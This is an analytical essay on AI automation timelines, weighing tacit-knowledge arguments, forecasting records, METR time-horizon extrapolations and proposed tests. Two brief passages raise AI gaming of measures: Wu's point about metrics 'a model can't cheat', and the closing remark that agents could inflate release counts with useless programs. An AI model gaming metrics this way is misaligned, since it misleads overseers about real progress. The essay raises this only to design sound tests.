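The gain from automating a task can also come slowly, even after a machine is good enough to do it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a worker's doubles in about 24 years. Most of the benefit therefore comes later, as the machine keeps improving, and weak links limit how much of it reaches the finished product, as they do in software.

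The three delays also affect one another. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that AI can't learn much more from the internet and has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. His example is self-driving cars, which "took decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the same problem for agents, which need feedback from real use to become reliable but are hard to use until then. The argument is convincing for cars and household robots but too strong as a general rule, because AI improved at mathematics by practising against automatic checks, without customers.

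### Knowledge that changes as people use it

The best surviving version of the claim is that a group's knowledge lies partly in its members' current practices, which they keep changing, sometimes in response to the machines. Any record is therefore somewhat out of date, and the only way to keep up is to take part. This version combines Collins's collective tacit knowledge with Hayek's local knowledge, and it doesn't depend on what experts can explain.

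Written rules need a community to interpret them. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. They also mention Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch's example of writing a genuine love letter. Once everyone knows the formula for love letters, a letter that follows it no longer seems genuine, so people have to keep changing how they write them.

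Collins still holds that language models lack this kind of knowledge. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues say that scientists learn what not to read through long face-to-face contact with other experts. They asked several models to write up an impossible discovery, in which a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralled into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two of the responses mentioned that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none mentioned that the detector could not have picked up the event.

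But the paper by Collins and colleagues also contains evidence against the claim. When they asked an ordinary version of ChatGPT about fringe theories of a constant in atomic physics, it mostly rejected them, and two physicists scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of mainstream views on the internet. If they are right, ChatGPT had picked up much of the physics community's judgment about what to ignore from written text.

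A model can also lag behind changing rules and still do the work. Suppose an office has 200 unwritten rules and changes 20 of them a year. A model updated every six months is at most 10 rules behind, and 5 on average, while an employee returning from a year's leave is 20 behind. The changes would prevent automation only if the model learned the rules much more slowly than people do, or had no access to them.

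Small pockets of human work could still last for decades. *Data-Driven Automation* presents an economic model in which data about a task accumulate as people and machines do it. Even when machines eventually take over everything, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If people still did 40% of tasks after 10 years and the share fell in proportion to 1/t, they would do 20% after 20 years, 10% after 40 and 5% after 80. This slow decline is a more plausible reason for human work to last decades than a skill that machines can never learn, but it applies to a shrinking share of the work.

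### What a new employee sees

New employees pick up a firm's local and collective knowledge from conversations, documents and corrections. An AI deployed inside the firm could have access to many of the same sources. If it can remember and use what it finds there, it should be able to learn what the employees learn.

Collins's own career gives this reply some support. He began a long stay among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s and, according to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), found by the end of the decade that he could join in their technical talk, although he wasn't a physicist. He called this ability interactional expertise. His experience suggests that someone can learn much of what a community knows by talking with its members, without doing their work. Collins talked with the physicists in person, though, and in 2011 he thought researchers should assume that physical immersion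 is necessary until someone proves otherwise.

In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is already turning local knowledge into something a company can store and move. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which flavour of ice cream a customer liked, but Walmart's headquarters can now often work this out from sales records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that bodily skill, rare situations and unusual preferences limit this change, but they expect the limits to shrink.

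But the AI has to be where the tacit knowledge is. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of a company's tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply, while a franchise's local staff often follow a manual. An assistant that reads only a café's messages would miss most of that knowledge. A new employee or an AI can also ask a colleague what the boss really meant, but people may be less frank with the AI.

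Heavy use of AI could reduce the knowledge that AI learns from. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which good advice from AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves. Each person makes better decisions now, but the community's shared knowledge can decline because fewer people add to it. That would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't protect anyone's job, because people would know less too.

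The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that machines cannot acquire collective knowledge, at least in offices where most work passes through a computer. The claim that an AI would learn as well as a new employee is still only a prediction, because none of the office tests kept an AI in one real workplace for months and compared it with a recruit who started on the same day.

### Limits of the comparison

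Seven cases are too few to represent all work, and these are not a random sample. Each involves a promise, usually made because the technology already looked promising. Nobody made a famous promise about roofing or home nursing, so the comparison probably makes tacit skill look easier to automate than it is. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings, 43.9% of tasks need a body, but only two of the seven cases, driving and robots, are mainly about physical movement.

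The possible causes also overlap. Mathematics has good records and quick checks, and its errors do little harm, so we can't tell from its rapid progress which of these mattered most. Larger samples have the same problem. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's data, a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight features, so tasks that are easy to learn in one respect tend to be easy in the others. Driving and freelance projects, though only two cases, are especially informative because some of their features make them easy to learn and others make them hard.

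Many of the table's entries are matters of judgment. Reading a rash, for example, could count as either somatic or collective knowledge. Most of the outcomes are also still unknown. If household robots become reliable in 2029, bodily skill will seem to have delayed automation only briefly. If they still need a remote operator in 2045, Brooks will have been right about the most important case for the tacit knowledge argument.

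## How promises and forecasts have scored, and what evidence would move the timeline

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about how soon AI will match people, checked other people's forecasts and his own against what AI had achieved. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

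AI also beat forecasts outside mathematics. Most forecasters expected models to succeed 80% of the time on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already at $100 billion in July.

Todd blames some of his misses on how he read low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. The best score on the Remote Labor Index first rose from 2.5% to 4.2%, which looked like almost nothing. It next grew 3.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, reaching 41.3%.

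### Tournaments and surveys

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and in March 2025 he had argued that AI might well match people by 2030, so his verdict needs checking against forecasts collected in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome for the four questions about AI's abilities that have known answers.

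| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so it's fairer to count them as one big surprise. If they were independent, the probability of all four would be one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts' figures.

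These forecasters underestimated progress in software, but they were too optimistic about heavy equipment. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they actually removed.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Pooling everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but the pooled forecasts still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions, which also covered weapons and energy, asked about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, the results are a reason to take trend lines seriously.

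A group of enthusiasts made much more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
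| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The volunteers predicted most benchmarks closely but underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also barely correlated with views about long-term risks. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the next few decades.

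### Famous promises

Well-known people's predictions have a worse record. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among the five predictions it had settled. The success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rather than from a company. He had bet that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents joining the workforce, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Six others were still open.

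Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones. Its grading is also strict. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and Amodei's prediction came true for the leading AI companies soon after its deadline. A larger record looks better. The annual State of AI Report, which investors produce, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. These are self-assessments, but the report publishes every verdict.

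A late success is a miss on the ledger, while Todd measures how late it was. His measure is more useful for judging whether "years" really means "decades". This is how it works out for the promises in the seven cases, as of December 2026:

| Promise | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy for cars | 2 years | 11 years so far | Over 5 |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | 5 years, or perhaps 10 | 10 years so far | Over 2 on the shorter date |
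| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides self-driving | 5 years | 10 years so far | Over 2 |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 20 months | 92 months so far | Over 4 |
| Szegedy, 2024: superhuman AI mathematician | 2 years | About 2 years, nearly met | About 1 |
| Musk, 2024: useful humanoid robots at Tesla | 17 months | 29 months so far | Over 1.7 |
| Altman, 2025: agents in the workforce | 12 months | 23 months so far outside software | Almost 2 |
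| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 6 months | 15 to 20 months at leading AI companies | About 3 |

Todd's rule, which amounts to a ratio between one and three, fits mathematics and code but would have badly misled anyone who applied it to cars. His review covers a period when most progress happened on computers, so there is little reason to trust the rule for robots.

### Why both verdicts can be right

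Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while the famous promises were mostly about its effects on businesses or jobs. In 2023 the same split already appeared in a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the error could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures had much to do with AI. One, for example, ranked supercomputers that mostly run physics simulations.

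Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Epoch AI quotes the remark and mostly agrees, but points out that customers have paid more for AI than even the enthusiasts predicted, which suggests they find it useful.

AI revenue can grow quickly without visibly changing national statistics. A hundred billion dollars a year is less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. If AI saved a fifth of the time on each of those tasks, it saved about 1.1% of all working time, which is hard to detect in an economy that normally grows by 2 or 3% a year. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

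The small effect so far is not very reassuring, because it mainly shows that AI started from a small base. The three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. If $100 billion grew at that rate for three more years, it would reach $11 trillion, or roughly a tenth of today's world output, though growth will almost certainly slow well before then.

### The incentive to exaggerate

People who promise rapid progress usually gain if others believe them. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the companies investing most in AI also make the boldest claims about it. Four of the largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI. That spending suggests they believe their claims, but it isn't independent support for them, because companies use the forecasts to justify the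 spending, which in turn makes the forecasts sound credible. A company may also invest because it fears a rival, whatever timeline it expects.

Most company leaders' forecasts have erred on the early side, as we would expect if they exaggerate. But people with no product to sell erred on the late side, often by more, so it makes sense to discount the leaders' dates rather than ignore them. Mustafa Suleyman predicted that most office tasks would be automated in 12 to 18 months. Stretching that by a factor of up to three moves the last date from August 2027 to August 2030. If automation took that long, his forecast would be three years off, but it would still arrive far too early to fit the claim that tacit knowledge resists automation for decades.

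Some of what insiders do is hard to explain as salesmanship. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to manage the speed of development. Talk of danger can also make a product sound powerful, so the statement isn't proof of sincerity. Sceptics have interests too (Rodney Brooks sells wheeled robots), and they have also been wrong. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus dismissed a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", though it turned out to be broadly right about mathematics.

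### The case for decades

Most current arguments that automation will take decades depend on how slowly organisations change and how much physical investment full automation would need, and include little about tacit knowledge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their position "AI as normal technology" and compare AI with electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but factories gained little until they rearranged their floors around electric motors, mostly in the 1910s and 1920s. A general-purpose technology can be ready for decades before most of its benefits arrive.

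The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* has revised its position as models have improved. It now accepts that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, and it recommends testing them on long, messy real projects as well as on benchmarks. In a July talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He also argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

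The lack of any large effect on employment so far supports him. But the exception for self-improvement is now large, because METR thinks AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The framework also gives no date. Hospitals and courts may well take decades to reorganise, but a new company built around agents wouldn't have to. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about every delay they describe, the delays would be caused by institutions rather than by a skill that machines can't learn.

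Ege Erdil, who co-founded an automation company and now works at Google DeepMind, made a more economic case. In April 2025 he expected AI to be able to stand in for any remote worker around 2045. He argued that each earlier leap in ability had required an enormous increase in computing power, and that such increases could not continue for long. Simple arithmetic supports this. If $300 billion of spending tripled every year, it would exceed world output in the sixth year. Progress that depends on ever larger computers must therefore slow by the early 2030s at the latest, unless chips or methods improve enough to compensate.

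Erdil also doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods so quickly that a fixed stock of chips and real-world data yields perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In a November 2026 conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave this a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years. If researchers must wait for experiments to run, adding a million automated researchers helps only up to a point.

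Erdil, the best-known advocate of multi-decade timelines, now has a median of 2040 for full automation. That is 14 years away, so he has moved to less than two decades. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His long timeline evidently doesn't depend on manual dexterity being impossible to automate. Brooks would be unlikely to agree with the laundry forecast.

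Panels of forecasters still give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June.

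The word "every" makes this a demanding milestone. If AI surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 but not the best child psychologists until 2050, the right answer would be 2050. The medians are therefore compatible with AI taking over much office work far sooner. They also leave out plumbing and nursing, where the delay could be longer.

Small differences in wording can move survey forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that fully automate every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. The time needed for adoption may explain part of it, but part is probably due to the phrasing.

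The researchers had moved the first of these dates from 2060 to 2047 since a survey a year before. Sarma and colleagues also cite some evidence that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The panel's latest medians, 21 and 24 years ahead, fall within that range. This pattern and the same groups' record on recent progress are good reasons not to rely heavily on these forecasts, though they may still be right.

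### The case for years

For some time, Patel argued more persuasively than anyone else that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

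His argument goes like this:

1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, as mathematics shows.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems, because a researcher can measure whether a new method trains a better model.
3. So AI will soon be as good as the best people at AI research.
4. Automated research will compress many years of progress into one.
5. The resulting systems will also learn from experience as people do, and so pick up the skills that today's models lack.

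Patel argues that AI's weakness at posing deep questions matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while an AI company will accept a method that works even if nobody knows why. He cites Anthropic's report that by August its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That figure is Anthropic's own and depends on what counts as leading.

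Patel changed his mind, but not because models had learned to do his office work. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor", and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He expects a chain of events in which better AI research leads to the missing ability, and that last step has the least evidence behind it.

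One critic, Cindy Wu, objected to the second step. She argued that somebody has to define a good measure before anyone can improve it, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. The November METR update gives Wu some support, because models designed no useful tests of AI. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

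In 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that it carried over less than they had hoped, so forecasters postponed their expected dates for AGI that year. They have since moved those dates earlier again. Given such large swings within two years, forecasters probably overreacted to the latest news in both directions.

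Of the groups that explain their forecasts, the AI Futures Project has published the shortest timelines. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that the revenue forecast was slightly too low, while OpenAI's value and the speed-up of research were behind the scenario. METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's view. If the pace of progress has doubled and about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7-fold (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. All of the group's forecasters now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AIs that it would prefer to the best human research team, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

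They wrote quickly and warned of possible errors in the model. The input is also uncertain, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Patel imagines all the progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026 happening in a single year. That would be about six times the earlier pace, far more than the threefold speed-up at the top of METR's range. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

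### Extending the trend

A rough calculation can show what "decades" would require. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models' time horizon at up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings from 27 hours to 2,000 is

log₂(2,000 / 27) = log₂(74) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months each, 6.2 doublings take about 22 months, which leads to the autumn of 2028.

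METR's tasks leave out local knowledge, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If a model faces the same handicap, its time horizon has to be 5 to 18 times longer. That requires another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about 8 to 15 months, which moves the projected date to between mid-2029 and the start of 2030.

An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and few employers would accept that. If success falls with task length as it did for earlier models, an agent succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks up to a nineteenth as long as its horizon, so requiring 95% adds another 4.2 doublings. The table shows when each target would be reached if the trend slowed to the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, and how slow the trend would have to be for each target to take 20 years.

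| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | Doubling time that makes it 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, half the time | 6.2 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 39 months |
| The same, with an 18-fold handicap | 10.4 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 23 months |
| The same, 95% of the time | 14.6 | 4.4 years | 8.5 years | 16 months |

Progress would have to become more than four times slower, and stay that slow, for even the hardest target to take 20 years, and almost 11 times slower for the easiest target to take that long.

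The timeline depends much less on the starting point than on the doubling rate. Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data implies that agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 13.3 doublings, or four years at the current pace. The 12-minute figure probably already reflects some of the local knowledge that METR's tasks omit, so it may need no further adjustment.

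Several things could make the calculation wrong.

The recent doubling time of about 3.6 months might not last. The rise from roughly an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, measured on two different sets of tasks, works out at a little over four months per doubling. Erdil's point about computing power suggests a slowdown within several years, while Patel and Lifland expect AI to speed up its own development. A slowdown starting in 2031 would come too late to affect most of the dates in the table.

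METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks with checkable answers. Nobody has measured a doubling time for work that depends on judgment. If that doubling time were two or three years, the sceptics would be right about such work. Results on freelance projects show no sign of a rate that slow, though some of the progress came from better tools.

A year's employment consists of hundreds of shorter tasks rather than one 2,000-hour task, and an employee who makes a mistake usually hears about it within days. A model with a horizon of a few weeks might do a whole job if it could use corrections as well as a person does. If it can't, even a very long horizon may not be enough. Missing local knowledge could also matter more in longer work, because an employee learns much more about a firm in a year than a maintainer needs to know to fix one bug.

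Finally, the calculation covers only skill at a computer. It leaves out manual skill and the time employers, regulators and customers take to act on what a machine can do. That delay can be long, as it has been in radiology. The calculation is therefore good evidence against the claim that tacit knowledge will protect office work for decades, but we can't use it to predict when the jobs will change.

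### Tests that could change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would make us revise a timeline. They suggest giving up long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. Both concern work where AI is already strong. The five tests below cover work where tacit or local knowledge should matter most. Their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could check them by the end of 2028.

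| Test | Result that favours years | Result that favours decades |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that nobody wrote down | Agents find nearly as many as a capable new employee does | Agents meet almost every stated requirement but still miss about half of the unstated ones |
| Six months in one job | Corrections per week fall as fast as for a human recruit | Corrections stop falling after the first few weeks |
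| Whole roles | Employers run ordinary office roles for a year with nobody finishing the work | AI does most of the tasks, but each role still has a person in it |
| Manual tasks in unfamiliar places | Robots succeed 95% of the time in homes they have never seen | Robots need a remote operator, or practice in each new home |
| Releases compared with code | Finished, used software grows almost as fast as code | Code multiplies while releases and use barely grow |

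The best current evidence on how models handle unstated requirements comes from Artificial Analysis's simulated office, where the stronger models did noticeably worse when the requirements were scattered over several files. A better test would leave some requirements unwritten, known only to a manager whom the agent could ask. It should also give the same job to people new to the firm, because they miss things too. If the agent never asked, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics, even if it wrote the report well.

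The six-month test is the most important of the five. An agent and a recruit would start on the same day under the same manager, who would log every correction. The firm would have to use the same model throughout, because an upgrade during the test could look like learning. It should also give some of the work to a fresh copy of the agent without the agent's notes. If that copy does equally well, the agent has learned nothing on the job.

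A test of whether AI can fill whole roles has to count the hidden help it gets from people. Waymo publishes how many people advise its cars, and an employer would need to report how many people help its AI agents, including colleagues who quietly fix the agents' work. Payroll data offer a second test. So far the decline has been among workers aged 22 to 25, but if AI were taking over entire roles, it would spread to experienced workers in the same occupations. Because payroll data reflect adoption as well as AI's skill, finding no such spread would support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly than it would support the claim about tacit knowledge.

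Where a robot is tested matters as much as the task, because folding shirts on its maker's table doesn't show that it can fold them elsewhere. A fair trial would put the robot in homes its maker did not choose, allow no remote control, and count every attempt, including failures. Erdil's prediction about laundry provides an early test at the end of 2027. If robots fold at human speed by then, but only in places where they have trained, Brooks's position will still be defensible.

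In software, researchers could repeat Demirer and colleagues' comparison of commits and releases every year. Agents could easily inflate the number of releases by publishing useless programs, so the count should include only software that people pay for or keep using. If releases grow nearly as fast as commits, instead of a sixth as fast, agents have begun to make decisions and review code as well as write it.
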